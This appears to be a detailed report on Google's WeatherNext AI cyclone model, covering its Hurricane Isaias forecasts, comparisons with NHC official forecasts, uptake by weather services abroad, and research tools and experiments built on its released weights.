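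His forecast put Isaias at 28.4°N, 87.6°W on Friday at 18:00 UTC and inland at 31.0°N, 87.6°W twelve hours later. A straight line between those points crosses the coast near the Alabama–Florida border at about 02:30 UTC on Saturday. Isaias came ashore near Destin at about 01:30 UTC on Saturday (9:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday). The forecast landfall was about an hour late and 65 miles (57 nautical miles) too far west. That distance is roughly a normal track error for a forecast made about two days ahead.

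| Forecast (Eastern time) | Full hours before landfall | Official track | Alerts on the US Gulf Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October, 5 p.m. | 76 | Approaching the northern Gulf Coast on Friday | None |
| 7 October, 11 a.m. | 58 | Further east, but west of GDMI and HCCA | First watches |
| 7 October, 11 p.m. | 46 | Still leaning on GDMI and HCCA | Warnings |
| 8 October, 5 a.m. | 40 | Ashore near the Alabama–Florida border | Hurricane Warning from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the Bay–Gulf county line in Florida |

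If forecasters had followed GDMI more closely on Wednesday, their track would probably have been better, since the storm made landfall further east than even Thursday's official track. But Destin was well inside the warning area, which covered about 200 miles of coast, so people there were warned even though the track was too far west. Caution may have had a bigger downside at the western end of the area. Ocean Springs is about 140 miles west of Destin, and a forecaster more confident in the eastern track might have been able to leave coastal Mississippi out of the Hurricane Warning.

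The storm's speed mattered at least as much as its path. The NHC aims to issue warnings 36 hours before dangerous winds arrive. The physics-based ensembles had Isaias arriving at least 24 hours late, so a warning based on them and meant to give 36 hours' notice would have given at most 12. The NHC took the faster forecasts seriously on Wednesday morning, which gave people on the coast more than two days to prepare.

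The official intensity forecast was also good at landfall. On Thursday morning, Papin expected winds to peak at 110 mph, at the higher end of the guidance and close to HCCA and GDMI, then ease to 105 mph before the storm reached the coast. Isaias came ashore with winds of 105 mph, after a peak that NOAA puts at 120 mph. Because Thursday's official intensity forecast was close to GDMI's, the official forecast's advantage on intensity over the whole storm may have come mostly from other cycles.

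Isaias is better evidence of GDMI's influence than Hurricane Melissa was in 2025. About 40 hours before Isaias made landfall, the forecaster named GDMI as a main basis for the track forecast, whereas the claim that the model made forecasters more confident during Melissa rests largely on later accounts.

### HurriLab's analysis of Isaias

After the storm, HurriLab used the fair energy score to compare the ensembles' forecasts of Isaias, and Lowry published the results a week after landfall. The score extends CRPS to positions on a map and adjusts for ensemble size, so a 1,000-member ensemble has no automatic advantage over a 50-member one.

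Google's versions had very low scores at every lead time. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA also clearly beat those institutions' physics-based ensembles, whose track errors were more than double the five-year average. The other AI ensembles therefore shared much of Google's advantage on Isaias, though Google's versions also beat them. Brown told AFP that AI models seem to be good at quickly picking up changes in complicated steering patterns, which would fit this storm.

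HurriLab also compared landfall predictions. Google's ensembles predicted the time to within a few hours three days ahead, and came closest to the actual location at Destin.

Hogsett led the integration of AI models at the NHC before he left to launch HurriLab in June 2026. Because he also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, his company's analysis is not an independent check on Google's model. His involvement is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and other researchers with the archived ensembles could repeat the calculation.

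A more serious limitation is that the analysis covered only one storm, on which the physics-based models did unusually badly. HurriLab also compared only ensembles, which left out the official forecast because it gives a single track. The analysis therefore provides no evidence on whether Google's model beat the NHC's forecasters.

Hogsett told Lowry that the AI models were both accurate and consistent for Isaias. But GDMI's forecasts for Lowell a month earlier had been unsteady and slow to settle, so forecasters can't assume it will be consistent for every storm. Brown warns that individual models can "wildly flip" from one cycle to the next.

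### How far forecasters should lean on the model

The NHC advises the public to rely on its official forecast, which Hogsett, while still at the centre, called the most skilful and consistent. In its June 2026 list of models, the centre also states that official forecasts have smaller errors on average than any individual model. Michael Lowry, who once advised the NHC, told Meszaros that Google's model is "by far and away, the best performing computer model that we've ever seen."

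The track scores support Lowry. GDMI beat the official forecast at most lead times in 2025 and was ahead again in the 2026 tallies. The NHC's statement about individual models was therefore already wrong for recent track forecasts when the centre updated its list in June, two months after its own audit. The statement may still be true over several seasons, since GDMI has existed for only two, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know which track forecast to trust this year.

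The NHC compares better with GDMI on intensity. Its official intensity forecasts matched or beat GDMI's at most lead times in 2025, and beat them for Isaias. HCCA also had lower intensity errors than GDMI in the September 2026 tally. This doesn't contradict Lowry, who was talking about individual models, because HCCA combines several.

The evidence on consistency also favours the NHC, but there is less of it than Hogsett's statement suggests. The audit shows that official forecasts are steadier than those from several older models and consensus aids. The only evidence on GDMI is Franklin's analysis of Lowell. An official comparison of consistency over a whole season would be more useful than another ranking by average error, especially if it also measured how early each forecast settled near the right answer.

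Lowry doesn't want the model to replace forecasters, and he values the steadiness of the official forecast. He and the NHC seem to differ mainly in emphasis. The harder practical question is what a specialist should do when GDMI disagrees with the official track. GDMI has been more accurate on average for two seasons, which is a strong argument for moving the forecast further towards it than the NHC did on 7 October.

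One argument against using the model in official forecasts is that nobody can yet explain why it makes a particular forecast. Brian McNoldy told Meszaros that this makes him uncomfortable, because meteorologists like to know why an answer is right. With a physics-based model, a forecaster can sometimes see that a trough is in the wrong place and discount the predicted track. GDMI's weather maps allow some of the same checks, but they don't show how the network reached its result.

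Average errors can also hide rare but serious failures. The audit found that a few very bad forecasts, such as those for Philippe in 2023, raise the NHC's own average track error. The published tallies for GDMI give only averages, so they don't show how bad its worst forecasts are. Blending models offers some protection, because a single model's failure has a limited effect on the combined forecast. Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, gives a similar reason for the centre's approach, saying that each storm presents different challenges.

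Consistency is a weaker argument for human judgment than it may seem, because a simple formula could also make GDMI steadier, for example by moving the track only halfway from the previous official forecast to each new GDMI run. If the official forecast were no more accurate or consistent than that formula, forecasters would be adding little to the track itself. Any advantage it did have would be a fair measure of their judgment. The NHC keeps the forecasts needed for this test, which would be worth running on all the storms of 2025 and 2026.

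Forecasters also do work that track and intensity scores don't measure. In *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, Cangialosi showed an audience Google's forecast for Melissa and asked whether it was enough to make decisions from. That kind of forecast wasn't enough for Lowell, because the Hurricane Watch depended on both where the centre would pass and how far the winds would extend towards Kauaʻi. GDMI includes wind radii, which can help, but forecasters still have to decide which islands need a watch and when to issue it.

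## Use by weather services outside the United States

By early December 2026, no weather service outside the United States seems to have publicly reported running the released WeatherNext weights, even as a trial. Lack of expertise does not obviously explain this, since government forecasters or researchers in China, Hong Kong, Japan and the Philippines had already run GraphCast, an older open model from Google DeepMind. The clearest case of a foreign service receiving Google's newer cyclone forecasts is the Philippines, whose weather service gets finished forecasts rather than running the model itself.

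### The Philippines

PAGASA, the Philippine weather service, signed an agreement in November 2025 with Weathernews, a private forecasting company in Japan. *Accelerating collaboration with public institutions around the world*, published by Weathernews, says the company will supply PAGASA with Google's cyclone and flood forecasts alongside Weathernews' own forecasts. A month later, Google wrote in Manila Bulletin's *Google's AI models are helping forecast extreme weather in the Philippines* (2025) that the model was becoming one of PAGASA's forecasting tools. Both accounts come from suppliers, and neither describes a case in which Google's forecasts changed a storm warning.

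PAGASA also runs AI models itself. The Typhoon Committee's *Activity Report 2025* (2025), which collects accounts from weather services around the western Pacific, lists GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, each started from both an American analysis and an ECMWF one. PAGASA was still connecting them to a tracker and was also testing a local model from the American company Atmo. Early versions of the Atmo model were slightly worse than ECMWF's main physics-based model at predicting storm tracks and very poor at predicting intensity.

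PAGASA is a natural candidate to try the WeatherNext weights because it already obtains ECMWF analyses, Google's code includes a tracker, and intensity was the weakest part of the Atmo forecasts.

### Japan

Typhoon Jangmi hit Okinawa on 1 June 2026 and came ashore on Japan's main island a day later. Weathernews' *Typhoon No. 6 (JANGMI) in 2026* (2026) compares the errors of nine sets of track forecasts, six from physics-based models and three from AI models. Google's live ensemble mean had the lowest errors throughout, below about 200 km even at five days. GDMI's average error at that lead time in the Atlantic in 2025 was about 320 km, so Google's model did unusually well on Jangmi. But this was one storm, and Weathernews is not neutral, since Google DeepMind named it in June 2025 as one of the organisations helping to improve the models.

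Weathernews can use Google's forecasts in its advice to businesses, but Japan's Meteorological Service Act limits what it can show the public. According to Weathernews (2025), the Act requires typhoon tracks on television, in newspapers and on public websites to be based only on information from the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA). A Japanese broadcaster therefore can't show Google's track in place of the official one.

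It is unclear whether JMA's forecasters consult Google's live feed. The agency's researchers have worked with older AI models, and one of their experiments is relevant to the risk of starting a model from an unfamiliar analysis. In *Tropical cyclone track and intensity predictions in the western North Pacific basin* (2025), Yamaguchi, Ikuta and colleagues ran Pangu-Weather from JMA's analyses for all the typhoons of 2021 to 2023. Its track errors were significantly smaller than those of JMA's physics-based model. It reduced that model's tendency to move storms too slowly near Japan, but it didn't correct the cases that many physics-based models got badly wrong, and it made storms too weak.

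That is encouraging for services that would rather start from their own analysis than from ECMWF's, but WeatherNext wasn't tested and could be more sensitive to the change.

JMA's researchers also tested combinations of four physics-based models and three AI models (AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather) on storms from 2021 to 2024. Combining both kinds gave more accurate track forecasts than combining the AI models alone. A service that adopted WeatherNext would probably do best to keep its physics-based guidance too.

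### The UK Met Office

The Met Office helped develop WeatherNext, but there is no public sign that it has adopted the model. Two of its scientists co-wrote the *Nature* paper. Google DeepMind lists Met Office forecasters among the experts who took part in the research, along with unnamed "weather agencies around the world".

Neither organisation seems to have published details of what the Met Office evaluated, which storms it used or what it found. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone forecast verification* page has seasonal reports on its own global model. Readers therefore have no separate British scores to compare with the NHC's. Such scores would be especially useful because the Met Office scores forecasts for storms in every ocean.

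The Met Office is running its own AI model, FastNet, starting from its own physics-based analysis. The Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* describes these daily forecasts as a non-operational research trial. The Met Office expects future systems to combine AI with physics-based models, partly because AI models may struggle with rare or extreme events. Outside tests of WeatherNext support that concern more for peak wind speeds than for the location of the strongest winds.

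### Chinese models and Hong Kong's choices

According to the Typhoon Committee, China's National Meteorological Center developed a global AI model called FengQing with Tsinghua University. It also runs Pangu, Fengwu (from the Shanghai AI Laboratory), Fuxi (from Fudan University), GraphCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet. All of them start from ECMWF analyses, so the centre still depends on European data even when it uses Chinese models. To correct forecasts that make storms too weak, the centre trained another network on the atmosphere around each typhoon, which cut the average intensity error by 40 per cent.

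Some claims about these models are hard to assess. Typhoon Dolphin struck eastern China in August 2026. Sun Zhi of Techwind, which handles Fengwu's industrial uses, told AsiaOne (*China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme weather intensifies*, 2026) that Fengwu had predicted the landfall five days ahead to within 30 minutes and 30 km. Even the best models usually miss by far more than that at five days, so luck must have helped. A supplier can also choose which forecast to publicize after the storm. Sun acknowledged that AI models still lag behind conventional ones in predicting intensity.

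Another Chinese project addresses a gap in WeatherNext, whose ensemble members all start from the same analysis. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Fudan University gave the Fuxi model slightly different starting states, designed to produce a range of credible typhoon tracks. *Chinese researchers develop AI-driven system to improve typhoon track forecasts* (Du, 2026) reports that, in tests on 62 typhoons, the method matched leading operational ensembles at one day and outperformed them from then to five days. The largest reduction in track error was 32 per cent. The method needs no retraining, so a service with modest computers could try it on an open model.

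The Hong Kong Observatory has put AI forecasts on a public website since 2023, according to *How to Interpret Computer Model Weather Forecasts?* (Leung and Ho, 2025). In 2025 the Observatory began combining several AI models with traditional ones in its operational track forecasts.

Choy and colleagues reviewed that first year and found that the AI models had smaller track errors than selected physics-based global models, settled on the right track earlier and changed less from run to run. GDMI's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell were unsteady compared with the NHC's official forecast, so they don't contradict this finding about physics-based models. Choy and colleagues caution that they had only one season of storms from one region, and that the AI models remain limited in forecasting intensity and wind structure.

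The Observatory addresses the underestimation of storm intensity by feeding the forecast from a global AI model into a high-resolution regional model that solves the physical equations. The AI model supplies the large-scale winds that steer the storm, and the regional model computes the detail near the storm's core. In a case study, this combination captured the rapid intensification of Super Typhoon Yagi in 2024 with only a small short-term bias.

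In 2026 the Observatory and the National Meteorological Center also installed a model that predicts rapid intensification. Li Qinglan's team at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology built it from four machine-learning algorithms. The Star's *Chinese AI improves forecasts as Hong Kong braces for super typhoons* (2026) reports that it had a higher hit rate and fewer false alarms than the NHC's forecasts for Atlantic storms from 2016 to 2020.

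That result is weak evidence of how well the model will perform in Hong Kong. The storms were in a different ocean, and the team ran its model after they had passed, whereas the NHC forecast them in real time. The NHC's guidance has also improved since 2020. The Observatory is still evaluating the model on live storms.

### The public record for other services

Several smaller services have described their AI guidance without mentioning WeatherNext. The table gives the public record for the services with the clearest accounts.

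| Service | AI models it has reported using or testing | Known link with WeatherNext |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Pangu, GraphCast, Atmo's local model | Google's forecasts through Weathernews |
| Japan | Pangu, GraphCast and AIFS, in research | None known |
| China | FengQing, Pangu, Fengwu, Fuxi, GraphCast, FourCastNet, AIFS | None known |
| Hong Kong | Several, including Fuxi, Fengwu, Pangu and GraphCast | None known |
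| Macao | AIFS in use, Pangu in testing | None known |
| South Korea | Three models in nine configurations, including Pangu and FourCastNet2 | None known |
| Malaysia | Tracks from other services' AI models; plans to run FourCastNet | None known |
| United Kingdom | FastNet, experimentally | Co-wrote the *Nature* paper |
| Malawi | Bris, in a pilot | None known |

Vietnam's weather service also has an agreement with Weathernews, but the company doesn't say whether it covers Google's forecasts.

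It is unclear whether forecasters in many of the places most exposed to cyclones use WeatherNext in any form. These include the weather services of Taiwan, India, Bangladesh, Australia, Fiji, Madagascar, Mozambique and Jamaica, and the French centre on La Réunion. It is also unclear whether the Joint Typhoon Warning Center, the US military's forecaster for the Pacific and Indian Oceans, uses it.

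A weather service's silence about WeatherNext is weak evidence that it doesn't use the model, since anyone can look at Weather Lab or run the weights without announcing it. Cyclone seasons in the southern hemisphere usually start in November, so by early December forecasters in Fiji or Mozambique had had the weights for only a few weeks of their season. Asian services had at least heard of Google's work, since an April workshop in Shanghai included DeepMind's models and had participants from Vietnam, Thailand, Cambodia, Laos and elsewhere (Typhoon Committee, 2026).

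Caribbean countries benefit indirectly from Google's forecasts because the NHC, which uses them, forecasts storms in their waters. Jamaica benefited in this way during Hurricane Melissa, whether or not its own forecasters looked at Google's output.

### Forecast-in-a-Box in Malawi

ECMWF offers poorer weather services another option, Forecast-in-a-Box, a software package that runs trained AI models on a machine similar to a desktop computer. Remete's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026) describes a pilot in Malawi, where farming employs 80 per cent of the workforce and cyclones, floods and droughts threaten the economy. Malawi's weather service first installed the package in 2025, and the developers then redesigned it completely.

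The package lets users start a forecast from ECMWF's free data, run it and view the results on a built-in map. They can choose from small models that run on a laptop, operational models from ECMWF and the Norwegian and Finnish weather services, and experimental models. Malawi runs a version of Norway's Bris model that the model's developers tuned for Africa with help from local experts.

The supplied models all come from ECMWF's Anemoi training framework and do not include WeatherNext. Users can add their own models through plugins, so someone could in principle add WeatherNext. That might help small services more than another release of weights would, because they would not each have to prepare the inputs separately.

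The pilot doesn't yet show that this approach gives Malawi better cyclone forecasts. Bris builds on AIFS, which forecast storms that were far too weak before correction, and may have the same fault. Lene Østvand, who manages the project for Norway's weather service, says only that the model is "good enough for this pilot".

### What a small service needs besides the weights

A service that wants live forecasts needs fresh starting data every six hours. For the full WeatherNext models, each analysis contains about 86 million numbers, or roughly 350 megabytes before compression. Most offices can download that easily, but a cyclone may cut the connection just when forecasters need it. The service also has to check that its free data source includes every variable the model requires.

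The output is much larger, at about 21 gigabytes for one 15-day forecast of 60 steps with about 87 million values each. A 50-member ensemble takes up about a terabyte, so a service that runs four ensembles a day would produce about four terabytes. It can avoid storing most of this by keeping only storm tracks and maps of its own region, but someone has to write and maintain the software to extract them. When PAGASA's head, Nathaniel Servando, told the Daily Tribune (2025) what AI forecasting would require, he put computing and storage first, followed by training for the people who use the data.

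Training can take years. Norway's weather service had been working with Malawi's since 2019, six years before the two services installed the first version of Forecast-in-a-Box. Short courses help, such as the five-day course the Hong Kong Observatory and China's weather service held in December 2025. But a small service still needs someone on the night shift who can tell a failed model run from a surprising forecast.

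Forecasters need to know how well the model predicts storms in their own region. Malaysia is close to the equator, where named cyclones are rare, but weak, unnamed storms still cause damage. Its weather service examined AI tracks for storms near the equator, found them promising, and plans a more thorough check that includes unnamed storms. Published scores for WeatherNext mostly cover recognised tropical cyclones, so forecasters can't use them to judge how well it predicts these weaker storms.

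Forecasters need additional models to predict floods and storm surges. WeatherNext predicts rainfall, but each square of its grid covers nearly 800 square kilometres, so a steep river basin of 300 square kilometres could fit inside one. JMA's researchers also found that AI models tend to predict too little rain, although they predict its location fairly well.

Philippine scientists have built two kinds of tool that could help. PTV News' *Future of weather forecasting* describes a model by Mesias and Bagtasa that estimates rainfall from a cyclone's track. Its most influential inputs are how close the storm comes and how long it stays. A good track forecast can supply both. PAGASA has used an AI flood-warning system for one river basin, the Laoag, since 2023, according to GovInsider's *AI supercharges satellite data for proactive disaster risk management in the Philippines*.

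To forecast storm surges, Macao is testing a model that relates local wind, gusts and air pressure to water levels in the Pearl River Estuary. This kind of model takes little computing, but it depends more than a conventional surge model does on a good record of past water levels. If a conventional model takes ten minutes to calculate one surge, 50 ensemble members would take more than eight hours on a single machine, longer than the gap between forecasts. The service would have to select a few members or look up surges it had already calculated for similar storms.

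Officials still have to decide how to act on the forecasts. Even with a thousand scenarios from Google, a mayor has to judge whether a 15 per cent chance of flooding is enough to evacuate a village. Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines in 2013, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) describes a continuing gap between the science of cyclone probabilities and their use in practice in *Using Probabilities to Improve Tropical Cyclone Preparedness* (2026).

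### Running the model locally or sharing a feed

The best argument for running a model locally is that it gives a weather service more control. A service with the open weights decides when to upgrade, so a mid-season change can't make its earlier scores out of date. It can also extract whatever maps it needs. Hong Kong's work on Yagi, for example, needed full weather fields from an AI model, which a file of storm tracks would not have included.

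Local work also builds expertise. Lucy Mtilatila, the director of Malawi's weather service, values the pilot because "the capacity and knowledge remain with us". A country that only receives finished forecasts has less chance to learn why they fail, and is worse off if the supplier withdraws them. Google DeepMind still calls Weather Lab an experimental research platform.

But running WeatherNext locally gives a weather service only limited independence, because every new forecast needs a fresh analysis. If the internet fails during a storm, a small service can rerun the model from the last analysis it downloaded, but the result would be about as useful as a track forecast downloaded from Google at the same time as that analysis. A local run would also probably repeat the mistakes in Google's forecasts, because both use the same weights.

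The evidence on accuracy also favours the feed for now. The live scores from the NHC and Weathernews are for forecasts that Google computed, and no service has published comparable scores for its own runs. A track file is small enough to download over a poor connection, and Google has already paid for the computing. If a service has two or three forecasters on duty, their time is probably better spent on local flooding than on keeping a global model running.

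Neighbouring countries can also divide the work. Members of the Typhoon Committee already exchange AI cyclone forecasts through a shared platform. PAGASA has partly integrated these into the system its forecasters use to write official forecasts, and Malaysia receives tracks from models that it doesn't run. Bouchet reports in slides on WMO's AI pilot projects that the exchanged AI tracks were generally better than those of traditional models. Vietnam wants the region's services to share more forecasts and observations in real time, according to VOV's *AI use in typhoon forecasting discussed at ESCAP/WMO Typhoon Committee meeting*.

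One well-equipped centre could run the WeatherNext weights for a whole region and distribute the tracks in the same way. Its neighbours would depend on that centre instead of Google, but they could help decide which version it runs and which storms it uses for testing. Tokyo already provides typhoon forecasts and satellite analysis to the committee's members, so the institutions needed for this already exist. A small service could begin by archiving Google's live forecasts for a season or two and scoring them against its own observations. This would cost little and give it a baseline for a later local or regional run.

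## Research tools built on the model

Researchers can also feed WeatherNext's forecasts into their own models. The best-documented example is TC-Next, which Wang and Chen developed with colleagues in Britain, the United States and South Korea. It combines a global model's weather maps with infrared satellite images of a storm to predict the storm's position and peak wind 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours ahead.

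### How TC-Next works

TC-Next takes in weather maps, satellite images, and the storm's recorded positions and peak winds from the past 24 hours, at six-hour intervals. It also takes in the global model's four forecast maps for the next 24 hours. The maps contain 12 quantities, including sea-level pressure, humidity, and winds at low and high altitude. The difference between those winds, called wind shear, can pull a storm apart when it is strong.

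One network processes the weather maps and another processes the satellite images. TC-Next cuts out the area around the storm from both, merges the two, and passes the result to a third network that works through the past 24 hours in order. The third network then steps through the forecast maps. At each step it predicts how far the storm will move and how much its peak wind will change. With v for the peak wind and u for the predicted change,

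v(six hours later) = v(now) + u

A 70-knot storm with predicted changes of 5, 10, 10 and 5 knots would therefore reach 100 knots after 24 hours.

The whole system has 3.6 million parameters, about 2 per cent as many as one of WeatherNext's four full-size networks, and takes about 65 minutes to train. Wang and Chen trained it on GraphCast forecasts of 801 storms from 1990 to 2017, mostly in the western Pacific. They then applied it to WeatherNext Cyclones' weather maps without retraining.

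### TC-Next against WeatherNext's own predictions

The test covered 29 western Pacific storms from 2025. Wang and Chen compared TC-Next with the direct predictions that WeatherNext Cyclones makes through its storm maps. When TC-Next started from real-time estimates of each storm's position and strength, the average intensity errors were:

| Lead time | TC-Next | WeatherNext's direct predictions | Difference |
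|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3.9 knots | 8.0 knots | 4.0 knots |
| 24 hours | 7.3 knots | 9.5 knots | 2.2 knots |

TC-Next and WeatherNext's direct predictions had nearly equal track errors. The direct predictions missed by 37 km at 6 hours and 60 km at 24 hours. TC-Next was slightly better at both times, and less than 0.6 km worse at 12 and 18 hours.

Much of TC-Next's intensity advantage may come from its starting point. It adds its predicted changes to the storm's reported peak wind, while WeatherNext has to estimate the current wind from the weather maps. This would explain why the gap is widest at 6 hours and shrinks by almost half by 24 hours. A fairer comparison would first shift WeatherNext's predictions to match the storm's reported strength, as the NHC does for GDMI. It would also include a forecast of no change in strength, which could be hard to beat at 6 hours.

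Wang and Chen also scored four WeatherNext members separately and averaged their errors, so the result doesn't show that TC-Next would beat GDMI, which is an ensemble mean.

The satellite images contributed little. Wang and Chen trained a second version without them and compared the two on GraphCast forecasts for 57 storms from 2019 and 2020. Removing the images raised the 24-hour track error from 69.2 to 71.4 km and the intensity error from 7.45 to 7.60 knots. At 6 and 12 hours, the intensity forecasts were very slightly better without the images. Wang and Chen did not repeat this test with WeatherNext's maps.

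Wang and Chen don't say where the WeatherNext maps came from, so it is unclear whether TC-Next used the released weights or archived forecasts. They name an archive for two of the other models they tested, but none for WeatherNext. They also used four members, which would fit one run of each of the four released networks. Both details suggest that TC-Next used the weights, but neither is conclusive.

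TC-Next's forecasts are too short to cover most of the period in which officials prepare for a storm. Its longest forecast, at 24 hours, would come about a day too late to help the NHC decide whether to issue a watch. TC-Next also can only forecast storms that already exist, and it gives no probabilities. Its range is long enough to test how well it predicts rapid intensification, but Wang and Chen don't report such a test.

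TC-Next may be more useful for comparing weather models than for issuing forecasts. The tracking program TempestExtremes found the storm in 54 to 70 per cent of the 2019–2020 cases, depending on the weather model, while TC-Next produces a forecast for every case. When both produced a forecast, TC-Next's track errors were 15 to 49 per cent lower. However, TC-Next was trained on GraphCast's forecasts, so it may favour models whose errors resemble GraphCast's.

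### Other tools and adapted versions

*AFDBench* (2026) uses WeatherNext 2 to test whether a language model can write the forecast discussions that US weather offices publish. It covers 13 offices in seven climate regions. The language model receives WeatherNext's forecasts of temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall, along with the ensemble spread, and must write a discussion that matches the data and the professional style. The main limitation is that each example includes the forecast for only one moment, while human forecasters describe how the weather will change over several periods. This kind of tool needs only finished forecasts, so it could use Google's feed as easily as a local run.

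A storm-surge model could use another of WeatherNext's outputs, the distance from the storm's centre to its strongest winds. Alet and colleagues left this distance out of their published scores because the records are sparse. They report in the *Peer Review File* that WeatherNext predicted it with lower errors than HAFS and ENS at all lead times in 2023 and 2024, but say they are not comfortable publishing that result in the paper. Surge modellers would therefore need to test this output against well-observed storms before relying on it.

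Insurers and emergency planners may have more use for the large ensemble. Suppose protecting a site costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $1 million. Protection is worthwhile on average if the chance of damage is above 0.1 per cent, but a 50-member ensemble cannot show any chance between zero and 2 per cent. At this ratio of cost to loss, Alet and colleagues found that 1,000 members gave more useful forecasts seven days ahead than 50 members did five days ahead.

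Weather services can also adapt the model's weights. Google's switch from ERA5 to ECMWF's operational analyses took only 18,000 of about 575,000 training steps, although these steps needed more compute on average because many chained several forecasts together. A service such as JMA could try the same with its own analyses. The main risk is overfitting, since one region's record contains far fewer storms than the global record.

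Researchers can also add a second model. *DaYu-TC* (2026) describes a regional AI model that adds finer detail to a global forecast. In a test on 16 western Pacific storms from 2023, it reduced the peak-wind errors of three other global AI models by 23 to 29 per cent without retraining. WeatherNext already learns from storm records to make its direct predictions, so these may improve less than an ordinary global model's forecasts.

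### Why a coarse grid can be enough

Forecasters have long regarded a fine grid as the main requirement for predicting intensity. HAFS uses a 2 km grid around the storm, while WeatherNext uses a 28 km grid, so each WeatherNext cell covers nearly 200 times the area of a HAFS cell. Google DeepMind says WeatherNext's accuracy surprised scientists and calls the reason an open research question.

WeatherNext does not simulate the storm's core in fine detail. After a *Nature* referee objected to wording that implied it did, Alet and colleagues changed "resolve" and "simulate" to "infer". This raises the question of how a coarse map can contain enough information to estimate a peak wind it can't show.

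Part of the answer may be that other variables reveal the storm's strength. The area of low pressure around a storm's centre, for example, is much wider than its ring of strongest winds. Alet and colleagues tested this idea on GenCast by estimating peak wind from the storm's central pressure instead of reading it off the wind map. This greatly reduced the average error and the tendency to make storms too weak. Wind shear, moisture and sea surface temperature can also indicate whether a storm is likely to strengthen.

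Another possible explanation is that the network learned from storm records how to correct the coarse maps. This would fit Google's finding that its storm maps gave better intensity forecasts than its weather maps. But the correction may not need to be part of the weather model. ECMWF's AI model has a similar grid and was not trained on storm records, yet with the separate correction in *AIFS-TC* it roughly matched Google's live intensity forecasts for 2025.

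This is good evidence that coarse forecasts contain much of the information needed to predict intensity. It also weakens Google's argument that training on weather and storms together is critical. The comparison isn't perfect, because the correction, like TC-Next, uses the storm's reported strength. But that information should matter less several days ahead, and the test ran to seven days. Such corrections also take little time to try. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic AI model, built this one in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

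A third possibility is that much of the detail on a fine grid is hard to predict. A model can simulate the core on a 2 km grid and still get the intensity wrong if it starts with an inaccurate picture of the core. If so, HAFS would gain less from its resolution than its physics suggests. Alet and colleagues found that WeatherNext's errors grew with storm strength, but that its advantage over HAFS showed no significant relationship with strength. This fits the idea, because any benefit from HAFS's finer grid might be expected to be greatest in the strongest storms, where the core matters most. However, they compared an ensemble mean with a single HAFS run.

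The grid may still reduce accuracy even though average errors are low. During rapid intensification, Google's forecasts in the *AIFS-TC* test had an average error of 23.8 knots, compared with 20.1 knots for the NHC's human forecasters, so these cases are hard even with finer models available.

Comparing WeatherNext's versions doesn't answer the question either, because they differ in more than their grids. The 111 km mini version has larger errors than the full model, but this may be partly because its network is smaller, and it was still better than earlier models on most measures. Rasp and colleagues changed the network and the inputs as well as the grid in WeatherNext 3.

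### Experiments with the open weights

The most direct test of resolution would be to train otherwise identical networks on several grids. A researcher could use less computing, and avoid training, by blurring the starting maps within about 200 km of a hurricane's centre, leaving the rest unchanged, and measuring how much the predicted peak wind falls. If it fell little, most of the useful information would have to be in the surroundings. The researcher could then restore the core and change the wind shear or sea surface temperature around it.

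Each pair of runs should use the same network and the same random numbers, so that any difference comes from the altered map. A three-day forecast takes about 12 seconds on one of Google's chips, so running 50 members for each of 100 storms under five sets of conditions would take about three and a half days. Google's cloud service isn't enough for this experiment, because it returns weather fields, not storm maps.

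The results would need careful interpretation. A hurricane with a blurred core and an otherwise normal environment may be unlike anything in the training data, and researchers may learn little about real storms from the network's response to it. Small changes reduce this risk, and researchers could make the same changes in a physics-based model for comparison.

Retraining would help show what the storm records contribute. A laboratory could train a network on weather alone, freeze it, and then train only the layers that produce the storm maps. If this version predicted storm intensity as well as the full model, that would mean the weather network already contained the necessary information. The released weights alone don't allow a clean test, because storm records have already influenced all their layers. Training the mini version from scratch would take much less computing than training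 a full-size network.

Researchers could also use the mini version to test different radii for copying storm data to the grid. In training, Google copies each storm's recorded values to the grid points within 120 km of its centre. Near the equator, that circle contains about 58 points on the 28 km grid but only about four on the 111 km grid. Google did not test other radii. When a referee asked what would happen with a different one, Alet and colleagues replied that testing it would require expensive retraining.

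Researchers could also study the network's internal activity. A common method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) applies this method to GraphCast and compares the features with the position, intensity and pressure of cyclones in 2018 and 2019. If a feature in WeatherNext matched recorded peak winds better than the winds on the forecast map did, it would be worth investigating further.

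Even after finding a match, researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the forecast changes before concluding that the network uses it. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) reports that MacMillan and Ouellette did this with a cyclone feature in GraphCast and produced coherent changes in its forecasts of developing hurricanes. It also cautions that such features may depend on the network's design and behave differently in different weather. Researchers could compare WeatherNext's four separately trained networks as a check, because a feature that appears in only one of them is more likely to be an accident of training than a general way of estimating a storm's strength.
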